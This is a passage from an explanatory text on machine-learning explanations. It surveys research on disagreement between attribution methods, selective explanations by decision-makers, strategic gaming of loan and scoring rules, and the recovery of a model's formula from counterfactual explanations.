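Small changes in the inputs can also change the explanation. If the bank counts income only up to 5,000, a gradient method gives income a value of 2 for someone who earns 4,990 and 0 for someone who earns 5,010. Both values are correct, but two almost identical people get different explanations. For images, Goethals and colleagues cite evidence that changes too slight to notice can drastically alter a saliency map while the model's output stays the same.

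Finally, two models can make nearly the same decisions while relying on different inputs. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ even where the predictions matched. On the German credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant under one model and tried them on another model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half changed the second model's decision. The changes that would get an applicant approved can therefore depend on which of two models the bank deployed, even if both would have refused the original application.

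### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between them. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They said two explanations disagreed when they had different top inputs, put them in a different order or gave them different signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

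Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts only the inputs in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign in both. In the loan example, Gradient and SHAP have the same top two inputs, missed payments and years in the job, so their feature agreement for k = 2 is 1. The two inputs are in opposite orders, so rank agreement is 0. Only one has the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.5.

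Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods) on four datasets. One model used seven inputs to predict whether defendants had a high or low COMPAS score. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Feature agreement, the share of top-five inputs that two methods had in common, was higher. But any two lists of five inputs out of seven share at least three, so it could not fall below 0.6. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data than on the COMPAS data.

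For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is a strict measure, since two lists of the same words would score 0 if one list were shifted by one place. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches of an image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that rank individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, so there is no single rate of disagreement. Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used samples large enough for the attributions to settle and calculated the Shapley values for the COMPAS model exactly.

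They also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. Each of 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS model's predictions. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer that it depended. Participants chose the SHAP explanation in 67% of the cases that included one, and Gradient × Input in only 7%. Some cited a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, and others said SHAP and LIME suited tabular data. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better.

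Explanations are partly meant to reveal when a model uses something it shouldn't, so a developer who relies on intuition and discards a surprising explanation may discard evidence of a fault. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, a small sample, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the matter, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. Measuring would not always have settled it either, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that different measures of faithfulness can favour different explanations.

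Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree by adjusting a setting during training. This would spare users conflicting answers, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, two methods can agree and both be wrong if they both fill in missing inputs with unrealistic values.

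### Why no ranking can meet every requirement

One might hope that a better method would end the disagreement by producing a definitive ranking of the inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this is impossible under a condition that strongly correlated inputs often meet. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input j above input k whenever the model's attribution to j is larger.
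- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The attributions here measure how important an input is to the model overall, not in one person's case. The proof assumes that, for some pair of correlated inputs, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

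Suppose every applicant's savings equal one month's income. The bank could train either of these models:

Model A: score = 2 × income + 1 × savings

Model B: score = 1 × income + 2 × savings

Models A and B both give every applicant a score of 3 × income, so they fit the data equally well. Income matters more in model A and savings matter more in model B, so a single ranking that puts either one first is unfaithful to one of the models. A ranking that changes with the model is not stable, and one that ties income and savings is not complete. The general proof follows the same steps in four lines. Caraker and colleagues also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

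Retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change which input an explanation ranks first. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs, SHAP could rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least some instability of this kind. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.7, retraining no longer reversed the order once one input's true effect was about a fifth larger than the other's.

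Despite this result, a bank that has deployed model A can truthfully and consistently rank income as the most important factor, though the ranking may change when the bank retrains the model. Explaining model A is sensible for an applicant who wants to know about one refusal, because model A made the decision. It is less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to know whether the bank's approach to lending relies on a particular input, since the answer may depend on a random seed.

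The bank could instead give up completeness and report a tie. A letter might name income and debt ratio as joint reasons, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for such pairs. To find tied inputs, they train many models and average the models' attributions. In simulated data, the order of two correlated inputs differed between repeated runs 16% to 19% of the time with single models and 3% to 4% of the time with averages over 25 models.

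Averaging takes more computing time and changes what the explanation describes. The average describes a typical model from that training process, but the applicant's decision came from one particular model, which may rely almost entirely on income. A bank can also avoid the problem by removing one of the two inputs before training, but someone has to decide which one to remove.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

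If several explanations of a decision are correct, the organisation that made the decision usually chooses which one to give. Bordt and colleagues argue that the consequences depend on whether that organisation and the recipient share an interest. Data scientists who debug their own company's model benefit from having many explanations, but a bank that has refused a loan does not want its explanation to help the applicant prove discrimination.

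Bordt and colleagues argue that people need explanations to contest a decision or do better next time, and that a false explanation helps with neither. For a complicated black box, however, they say there is no unique true reason to discover, only different summaries of its behaviour. The provider picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Each choice can be reasonable, so an outside examiner has no grounds for calling the resulting explanation incorrect, even if the provider made the choices to suit itself.

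Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who can run the model on cases of the examiner's choosing. This examiner could check whether the explanations are consistent with the model, but could also test the model directly for discrimination, so they conclude that the provider's explanations are redundant. They regard post hoc explanations as unsuitable wherever interests are opposed. In their view, if society is unwilling to give a deployer any discretion, the only option is to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

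Regulators have a strong reason to test a model directly for discrimination, because a pattern across thousands of applicants rarely shows in one applicant's letter. Direct testing is less useful for recourse, because applicants can't learn from a regulator's audit what income they need. The explanation "You would have been approved with an income of 5,000" is useful even if the bank chose it for selfish reasons, provided that the bank approves the applicant once they reach that income.

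An interpretable model does not remove this discretion by itself either. The loan formula is very simple, yet the bank can still choose among at least three main reasons for the refusal. The applicant is protected only if the bank also publishes the formula, so that anyone can work out the other reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests.

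Goethals and colleagues ask what a provider could gain from choosing. They describe three motives:

- **Avoiding liability.** A bank that discriminates could give only explanations about income. A manufacturer of self-driving cars could choose the explanation that blames a crash on outside circumstances.
- **Acting on beliefs.** An employer that does not want older staff could give younger applicants easy steps towards a job and older applicants steps they can't take. The model might treat both groups fairly while the explanations did not.
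- **Making money.** A recruitment site could tell applicants that knowing Python would have got them an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course.

Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios and do not document any company doing these things. In each scenario the explanation can be technically correct, so a faithfulness test would not reveal the problem. An auditor would have to look at which explanations the provider held back, or compare the explanations that different groups receive.

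Some counterfactual software lets the deployer list the inputs that an explanation may mention. A deployer might leave out age and sex for an innocent reason, such as giving people advice they can follow, but then no explanation will reveal discrimination by age or sex. Developers can go further and build a system that shows harmless explanations while it decides on other grounds.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

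Outsiders can rarely compare a company's explanations with its real reasons. Advertising on Facebook was an exception, because anyone could buy an advertisement, choose who should see it and then read the explanation that users received. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users who had installed a browser extension. They also ran 96 advertising campaigns that reached at least one of these users, and for these they knew the exact targeting criteria.

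Facebook's explanations typically began with "One reason you're seeing this ad" and gave at most one of the criteria that the advertiser had selected from Facebook's lists. In 79 of the campaigns, Andreou and colleagues had combined two or three criteria. When they combined two of the same type, such as two interests, the explanation always gave the more common one. The explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games and photography mentioned only video games, which interested 915 million users, compared with 659 million for photography.

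The more common criterion is usually less informative. If an advertiser targets a sensitive trait together with something that applies to almost everyone, a rule like Facebook's produces a true explanation that leaves out the trait, which is the part the user would care about. When the targeting data came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, the explanation named the broker but not the trait, which could be the user's income or wealth.

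Some explanations also suggested reasons that did not exist. Andreou and colleagues did not specify a location in 65 campaigns, but Facebook still added to every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in a certain place, which was the user's current location. The researchers did not think Facebook was misleading people on purpose. According to the news site Quartz, Facebook responded that its review process aims to catch malicious advertisers before their ads appear.

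The study describes Facebook's system as it was at the time, and a badly explained advertisement does far less damage than a badly explained loan refusal. But a bank could use the same rule to choose which reasons to give applicants. Each refusal letter would be true, and applicants would have no way of noticing the pattern, because in the study only people who could set the criteria themselves could see it.

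### How a selected explanation affects trust

People who approve a system for use may depend on explanations as much as the people it judges. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation could persuade approvers to accept a model they would otherwise reject. They studied bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. The researchers first asked 47 law students which information a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

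Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored both of the inputs they wanted included. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three simplified explanations of it, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender shown | Jail and court history shown | Would trust the model |
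| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Each of the three explanations matched 97% to 99% of the model's outputs, so differences in fidelity can't account for the result. Participants had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The reasons they gave showed that they had mostly looked for race and gender.

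With about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The participants were students who had one explanation and no data. A court considering a real system could ask for its error rates by race. The experiment shows what can happen when an official relies on a summary the vendor selected, even if the summary reproduces nearly every decision.

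### Showing several explanations

One reply is that the variety of explanations is useful and that the harm comes from hiding it. Martens and colleagues accept that several explanations of one decision can each be reasonable, but warn that the differences may make explanations seem unreliable. Goethals and colleagues add that people refused a loan can benefit from seeing more than one counterfactual. The refused applicant would be better off knowing all three routes to approval, because only the applicant knows which of them is realistic.

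Lakkaraju and Bastani found a little evidence for this. They let six other students explore different explanations of the same bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result was similar when participants saw the model itself.

Sending more explanations would not have the same effect by itself, since a bank could send ten counterfactuals that all involve income. Mentioning that there might be other reasons, as Facebook's explanations already did, would not be enough either. The recipient also needs to know how the explanations differ. The bank could write: "Compared with our average applicant, you lost the most points for your short time in the job. You would have been approved with an income of 5,000, with no missed payments or with another sixteen months in the job." The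 applicant can then see that the first sentence depends on a comparison and that any one of the three changes would have been enough.

A bank can easily write such a letter for a formula with three inputs. With more than 100 counterfactuals, the bank again has to choose which ones to show, and the applicant has to trust that choice or be able to question it. The students who explored the bail model could ask about race because they, not the provider, chose what to look at.

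## How people use explanations to game a system

A letter that lists every route to loan approval helps applicants who only want to look qualified as much as those who want to qualify. Deployers often cite gaming as a reason to explain little. This is a good reason only if people can easily change the inputs and would not have worked out the rule without the explanation.

### When gaming pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats gaming as a contest between two players. One publishes a rule, and the other sees it and may change their inputs at a cost. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with how well the children do at school, but if a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books.

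In the model, a person with true inputs x presents whatever inputs y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts someone with inputs y and −1 if it rejects them, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their inputs only if the rule would otherwise reject them and they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

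Suppose approval is worth 10 to a loan applicant and each thousand of overstated monthly income means a loss of 3, counting the effort, the price of false documents and the risk of getting caught. An applicant will overstate by up to 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 thousand, which adds up to 6.67 points. The refused applicant from the earlier sections has a score of 5 and needs 4 more points. Claiming an income of 5,000 instead of 3,000 means a loss of 6 but brings an approval worth 10, so the applicant benefits from overstating. So does anyone else with a true score between 2.33 and 9.

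The bank can block this by raising the bar by the same 6.67 points, from 9 to 15.67. Nobody with a true score below 9 can then reach it for less than the loan is worth. But the bank now also refuses an honest applicant with an income of 4,000, two years in the job and no missed payments, whose score of 14 is well above the original bar. This applicant could still get the loan by overstating their income by about 830, at a cost of 2.50.

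*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a simpler version of this example, in which moving a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy, but only because every qualified person between the two cutoffs also games the system. The paper therefore defines a separate measure, the cost of strategy, for what qualified people spend on changing their inputs. A bank that looked only at its error rate would miss this spending, and would also miss that its rule rejects qualified people between the cutoffs if they are honest.

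Hardt and colleagues proved that a deployer can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of changing inputs is separable. A separable cost is a value that depends only on the inputs a person ends up with, minus a value that depends only on the ones they started with, or zero if the difference is negative. The cost of overstating income in the loan example has this form. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

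The guarantee also assumes that everyone faces the same costs, and according to *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), it does not extend to groups whose costs differ. Suppose the bank can check salaries with employers, and salaried applicants therefore pay 10 for each thousand they overstate, while self-employed applicants still pay 3. Salaried applicants can then add at most 2 points. With a bar of 15.67, the bank refuses qualified salaried applicants with true scores between 9 and 13.67. With a bar of 11, it judges salaried applicants correctly but accepts self-employed applicants with true scores as low as 4.33.

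A published rule can also give each applicant a probability of approval instead of a yes or no. If the probability rises evenly from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 13, each extra point raises the chance of approval by an eighth, which is worth 1.25. Overstating income by enough to gain a point costs 1.50, so nobody gains by cheating, even knowing the full rule. The drawback is that the bank would refuse one applicant with a score of 9 and approve another with the same score, and the only true explanation for the difference would be chance.

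### Telling gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against people's original inputs, so in their model an applicant who finds a better job after reading the rule counts the same as one who forges a payslip. A bank should care about the difference, because the better job makes repayment more likely.

A change is an improvement rather than gaming if it affects the outcome that the deployer wants to predict. Paying off a debt is an improvement because it leaves an applicant with more money for the new loan. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses holding several credit cards as an example of behaviour that may raise a score but has nothing to do with the true chance of repayment. Applicants can also fake an input that does affect the outcome. Income helps people repay, for example, but a one-month loan from a relative can make an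 applicant's income look higher without helping them repay.

Job tenure is harder to classify. If a long stay in one job protects people from redundancy, an applicant who waits another sixteen months becomes a safer borrower. But if steady people tend both to keep their jobs and to repay their loans, waiting raises the applicant's score without making repayment more likely. The bank's past data would look the same in both cases. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) cites the argument that separating gaming from improvement takes a full causal graph (a map of which variables affect which), but few deployers have one.

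An applicant can game a system without meaning to. Someone might stay in a job for sixteen months because a bank's refusal letter suggested it. They have been honest, but if tenure is only a sign of steadiness, they are a riskier borrower than their score implies. Each applicant who follows the same advice slightly weakens the link between tenure and repayment.

One remedy is to use only inputs that affect the outcome. Disclosure is then harmless or even useful. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam that gets students to study. A later version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), adds that this restriction can make predictions worse, because it excludes inputs that predict the outcome without causing it. It also notes that gaming, which usually does damage, makes an input more informative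 if the people who find that input easy to change are mostly those the deployer wants to accept.

### What each kind of explanation gives away

The full formula is the most useful explanation for someone trying to game a system, because it shows which input is easiest to fake and exactly how much to change it. Attributions and counterfactuals each reveal part of this information.

| What the refused applicant receives | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
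| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula and threshold | Every combination of inputs that reaches 9 | Nothing |
| Attributions of −2, −6 and −4 | Which inputs count against the applicant, compared with the average | How many points are missing |
| "An income of 5,000 would have been enough" | One change that works | The weights of the other inputs |

For an applicant who wants to cheat once, the counterfactual is nearly as useful as the formula. The applicant could learn from the attributions to lie about job tenure, but not by how much. Other people can use a counterfactual too, and applicants who pool many of them can reconstruct much of the rule.

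Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez asked how a deployer should choose counterfactuals if it expects people to act on them. In their model, each refused person receives one counterfactual and knows nothing else about the rule. They follow it if approval is worth more than the change would cost. The deployer picks from a limited set of counterfactuals, and the limit is there to stop outsiders from reconstructing the rule. The aim is to maximise

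average of π(x) × (P(repay | x) − γ)

where π(x) is the probability that the deployer approves someone with inputs x, γ is the repayment rate at which a loan breaks even, and the average runs over people's inputs after they have responded. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a simple method that keeps adding whichever counterfactual helps most is certain to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value.

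The researchers tested this on loan records from the online lender LendingClub and on a credit card dataset, simulating how people would respond. The counterfactuals they chose earned the lender more than giving no explanations or suggesting the easiest change, which is the usual practice. The advantage remained when people might also see explanations meant for somebody else. The researchers hope such results will persuade lenders to be more open.

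Two features of the model weaken that case. It assumes that anyone who reaches the suggested inputs becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had them, which rules out gaming. The most profitable policy also refuses some people who already qualify. Suppose loans break even at an 80% chance of repayment, and an applicant with an 82% chance could be induced to reach a profile with a 95% chance. The lender does better by refusing the applicant and explaining how to reach the better profile. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the extra effort is likely to benefit the applicant in the long run, but the applicant can't judge whether it will without knowing the rule or the other counterfactuals.

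*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models people who can cheat as well as improve, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Refused applicants in the model can follow the bank's advice, which makes them better borrowers, or copy the inputs of someone the bank is known to approve, which does not. Each approved profile and each piece of advice has some chance of becoming public, for example on a forum where applicants share information. The advice is especially useful to copy because it usually describes a profile just inside the approval threshold.

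Suppose a bank gains 1 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses 1 from each default. It tells five refused applicants what income they need, and all five earn it and repay. If seven others read the figure online, falsely claim to earn it and default, the bank is 2 worse off than if it had told no one. Chen and colleagues find that a bank in this position will often withhold advice from most refused applicants, and sometimes from all of them. Withholding advice makes approval harder to get on average and leaves some applicants with no way to get it except by cheating. The burden often falls most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

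Banks could instead demand proof, but checks sometimes wrongly flag honest people. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a third party, such as a government, pay part of the cost of following the bank's advice. In their model, these subsidies lead banks to give more advice and reduce the unfairness. The conclusion that banks will withhold advice depends heavily on how many people would falsely claim to meet a published target and how easily the bank could catch them. For example, a bank can disclose an income target much more safely if the tax office can confirm applicants' incomes than if applicants simply enter them on a form.

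### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how much accuracy a deployer loses by disclosing a rule to real people, which models like these can't show. They studied 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the latest version of their paper, describes an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets small loans by phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

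In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and used their phones as usual. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. These payments were assigned at random, so the researchers could measure how hard each behaviour was to change. People changed the number of texts they sent far more readily than the number of people they called during working hours.

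In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or some other trait, such as high intelligence. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard formula or a "strategy-robust" one that accounted for gaming. They also randomly varied how much participants were told. Some learned only which trait the app rewarded, while others also saw the formula in plain language and could try out different amounts of calling and texting in a calculator.

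The errors below are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true traits. These errors cover all the traits together.

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23% (plausible range 11% to 35%, based on the standard errors). Replacing a hidden standard formula with a disclosed robust one would increase error by 9.3% (plausible range 1% to 18%). Disclosure increased the robust formula's own error by 11%, which is more than 9.3% because the hidden robust formula was slightly more accurate than the hidden standard one. For the income guess alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was not statistically significant.

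The estimated losses also changed between versions of the paper, from 23% and about 8% in the 2020 version to 17% and 6% in the 2023 version. An online appendix from August 2026 has the same errors as the 2025 version. In every version, disclosure did harm and planning for it more than halved the harm, so these two findings deserve more confidence than any particular percentage.

Participants who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the measured changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw it. To look like high earners, those who had to guess tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although these changes were too small to rule out chance.

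A lender could not simply apply the 23% to its own business. Payments averaged under $4, close to the typical phone loan in Kenya at the time but far below a mortgage, and larger sums would give people more reason to cheat. But the app openly invited people to change their behaviour, nobody risked prosecution or had to repay anything, and texts are much easier to produce than payslips. The formulas were also weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income. The researchers preferred traits for which the two formulas differed clearly, which they acknowledge may be more open to gaming than average.

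The treatment also revealed much more than most explanations do. Participants saw every weight in the formula and had a calculator, while a refused borrower usually gets a sentence or two. Typical refusal letters would probably cause a smaller loss, at least until recipients began to compare them.

### Rules that allow for gaming

The robust formula puts less weight on inputs that people can easily change. Suppose a lender sets credit limits in proportion to a score, so each extra point benefits the borrower. An input has weight β in the score, and changing it by d units costs the borrower ½ × k × d², where a larger k means the input is harder to change. The change adds β × d points, so the borrower does best by choosing d = β ÷ k, which raises the score by β² ÷ k.

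If everyone had the same k, everyone's score would rise equally, and the lender could subtract the increase. But k varies between people. In Kenya, those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Suppose an input has a weight of 2, and k is 2 for one person and 1 for another. Their scores rise by 2 and 4 points, which gives the second person an undeserved lead of 2. If the lender halves the weight to 1, the scores rise by 0.5 and 1, and the lead shrinks to 0.5. Halving the weight halves the useful information from the input but cuts the distortion to a quarter.

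For a score with a single input, the robust method chooses the weight β and a constant α to minimise

average of (y − α − β × (x + β ÷ k))²

where y is the correct decision, x is a person's natural behaviour, and x + β ÷ k is their behaviour once the rule is in force. A standard method uses x alone. In the Kenyan income formula, the robust version cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 US cents. It also replaced a small payment for each text received with a deduction of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which was slightly harder to manipulate. The payment for each outgoing call, which was much harder to manipulate than any of these, fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

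Companies more often keep their rules secret and retrain them as behaviour shifts. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this for a case where gaming does serious damage. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, but people then adapted to it, and the squared error in use swung between about 1,500 and 4,200 in the first few rounds. The robust rule had an error of about 7. Retraining did better in a second simulation, which was based on the behaviour measured in Kenya. It came close to the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse again.

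The robust method needs an estimate of k for each input, and few banks could pay random rewards to thousands of customers to get one. Björkegren and colleagues instead surveyed 158 online workers and 13 experts about how much Kenyans would change their phone use for given payments. One respondent suggested earning a reward based on call length by calling a friend and leaving the line open all day. The survey estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations of the disclosed income formula, they still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured estimates did, but they brought no improvement for the intelligence formula.

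Rough estimates of cost can therefore be good enough in some cases. Hardt and colleagues had similar results with data on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier when only a little gaming occurred, even though their cost estimates were only roughly right. A robust rule still disadvantages honest applicants whose best evidence is an easily faked input. That evidence counts for less because the lender can't tell them from applicants who cheat.

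### How people learn secret rules

Secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming, because people can learn about a rule from its decisions even without explanations. Björkegren and colleagues describe a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. After working out the lender's algorithm, the fraudster took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company. By 2020, more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

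People can also game a system through insiders who know its rules. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Camacho and Conover (2011) of a Colombian welfare programme that gave local officials the rule for deciding who was eligible. The manipulation that followed was equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes about people who hid assets, or who borrowed and lent children. Compared with the Kenyan experiment, this is much stronger evidence that gaming can be costly when the stakes are high. It is weaker evidence against explaining decisions to applicants, because the programme had given the rule to officials, and a programme can't easily hide its rule from the officials who apply it.

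A question on a form is sometimes enough to prompt people to game a system, even without an explanation. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

Partial knowledge of a decision rule can do more damage than full knowledge. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the deployer's error rate when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. If this difference is positive, the deployer would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

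Suppose the bank has raised its bar to 15.67 to allow for gaming and keeps it secret. Applicants share what they know and wrongly conclude that the bar is 14. A qualified applicant with a true score of 10 overstates their income just enough to reach 14, so the bank refuses them. If the bank had published the bar, they would have spent 8.50 to reach 15.67 and got the loan. The guess is wrong only about scores between 14 and 15.67, but it leads the bank to refuse every applicant with a true score from 9 up to 15.67. All of them qualify and would have got the loan under a published rule.

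Ghalme and colleagues proved that, in general, when a wrong guess about a secret rule changes the decision about someone, the deployer would have accepted that person under a published rule. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, secrecy could make the deployer's decisions substantially less accurate, and it did the most harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. Secrecy can also make decisions more accurate, because some of the people rejected after a wrong guess would not have deserved acceptance.

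Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a deployer that keeps updating a secret rule while people respond to a weighted average of its old ones, much as students look at last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the deployer's mistakes. One possible factor is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget old rules. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10. People who have to guess the rule may change their inputs and still not meet it, and the deployer then learns from distorted data. When the rule is public, people who can't meet it have no reason to change anything, so the deployer sees their true inputs. These results are for deployers that use no randomness, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes. Secrecy might cause an ordinary lender far fewer extra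 mistakes.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

In the Kenyan study, by contrast, even the robust formula had a smaller error when it was hidden ($3.71 compared with $4.13), so the price of opacity was negative. Participants had a week at a time to guess the formula, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a formula for a trait later had to guess a hidden one for the same trait. Secrecy works well under such conditions. A bank that serves the same town for ten years, while brokers and online forums compare its decisions, is closer to the situation that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

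The case for secrecy is strongest for tax and fraud checks. The signs that investigators look for are often easy to avoid and do not cause the fraud, so someone who learns them can avoid detection without becoming more honest. Uncertainty can also be a deterrent. Björkegren and colleagues note that people who dislike risk will put less effort into gaming a rule when they are unsure what it rewards. A fraud flag can also lead to an investigation in which an innocent person can produce records, which limits the harm of not explaining the flag in advance. This protection is lost if the agency stops a payment as soon as its software raises a flag.

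For loans, parole and welfare, the harm comes from the decision itself, and people need to know the reason for it to contest it. Glenn Rodríguez wanted to correct an error, not to game the system, but the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from contesting his parole decision. Several inputs to a risk score like COMPAS are past events, such as earlier offences, which a defendant can't change in response to an explanation. Disclosing how these inputs affect the score would greatly help people with errors in their records and do little to help anyone cheat.

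A deployer can therefore decide separately whether to disclose each input. A bank risks little by telling applicants that a missed payment counted against them, because it can check the payment record and the applicant may be able to point out an error in it. It has more reason to hide the pattern of deposits that makes it suspect an applicant's apparent income is borrowed money. Telling applicants which data it holds about them, and letting them correct mistakes, reveals even less about how the bank decides. The law may require a bank to disclose more than it would choose to.

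## Personal data and decision rules that explanations reveal

An applicant can game a loan decision if an explanation reveals just one way to get approved. A competitor who wants to copy the bank's model needs the whole rule, but can sometimes work it out from a set of explanations. Explanations can also disclose facts about the person who receives them and about the past customers whose records the bank used to train the model.

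### How a few explanations can reveal a whole rule

A minimal counterfactual makes the smallest change that reverses a decision, so it lies on the boundary between refusal and approval. The refused applicant in the loan example has three such counterfactuals. Written as income in thousands, years in the job and missed payments, they are (5, 1, 1), (3, 1, 0) and (3, 7/3, 1), and each scores exactly 9. Someone who knows that the bank adds up weighted inputs, but doesn't know the weights, can call them a, b and c and write:

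5a + b + c = 9

3a + b = 9

3a + (7/3)b + c = 9

The only solution is a = 2, b = 3 and c = −4, which is the bank's formula. The outsider doesn't need to know that the threshold is 9, because assuming any other positive threshold would multiply all the weights by the same factor and lead to the same decisions. The boundary of a weighted sum with three inputs is a plane, and three points determine a plane.

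Recovering a linear rule with p inputs generally takes p independent boundary points. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the number of counterfactuals needed depends on how the software measures the size of a change. If it minimises straight-line distance, one is enough, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes are proportional to the weights. For the refused applicant, this counterfactual would be an income of 3,276, 1.41 years in the job and 0.45 missed payments. The proof assumes that inputs can take any value, but no bank would send this advice because nobody can have 0.45 missed payments. If the software minimises the sum of the changes instead, p + 1 counterfactuals are normally enough, or four for the loan formula, where the fourth covers the risk that the others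 overlap.

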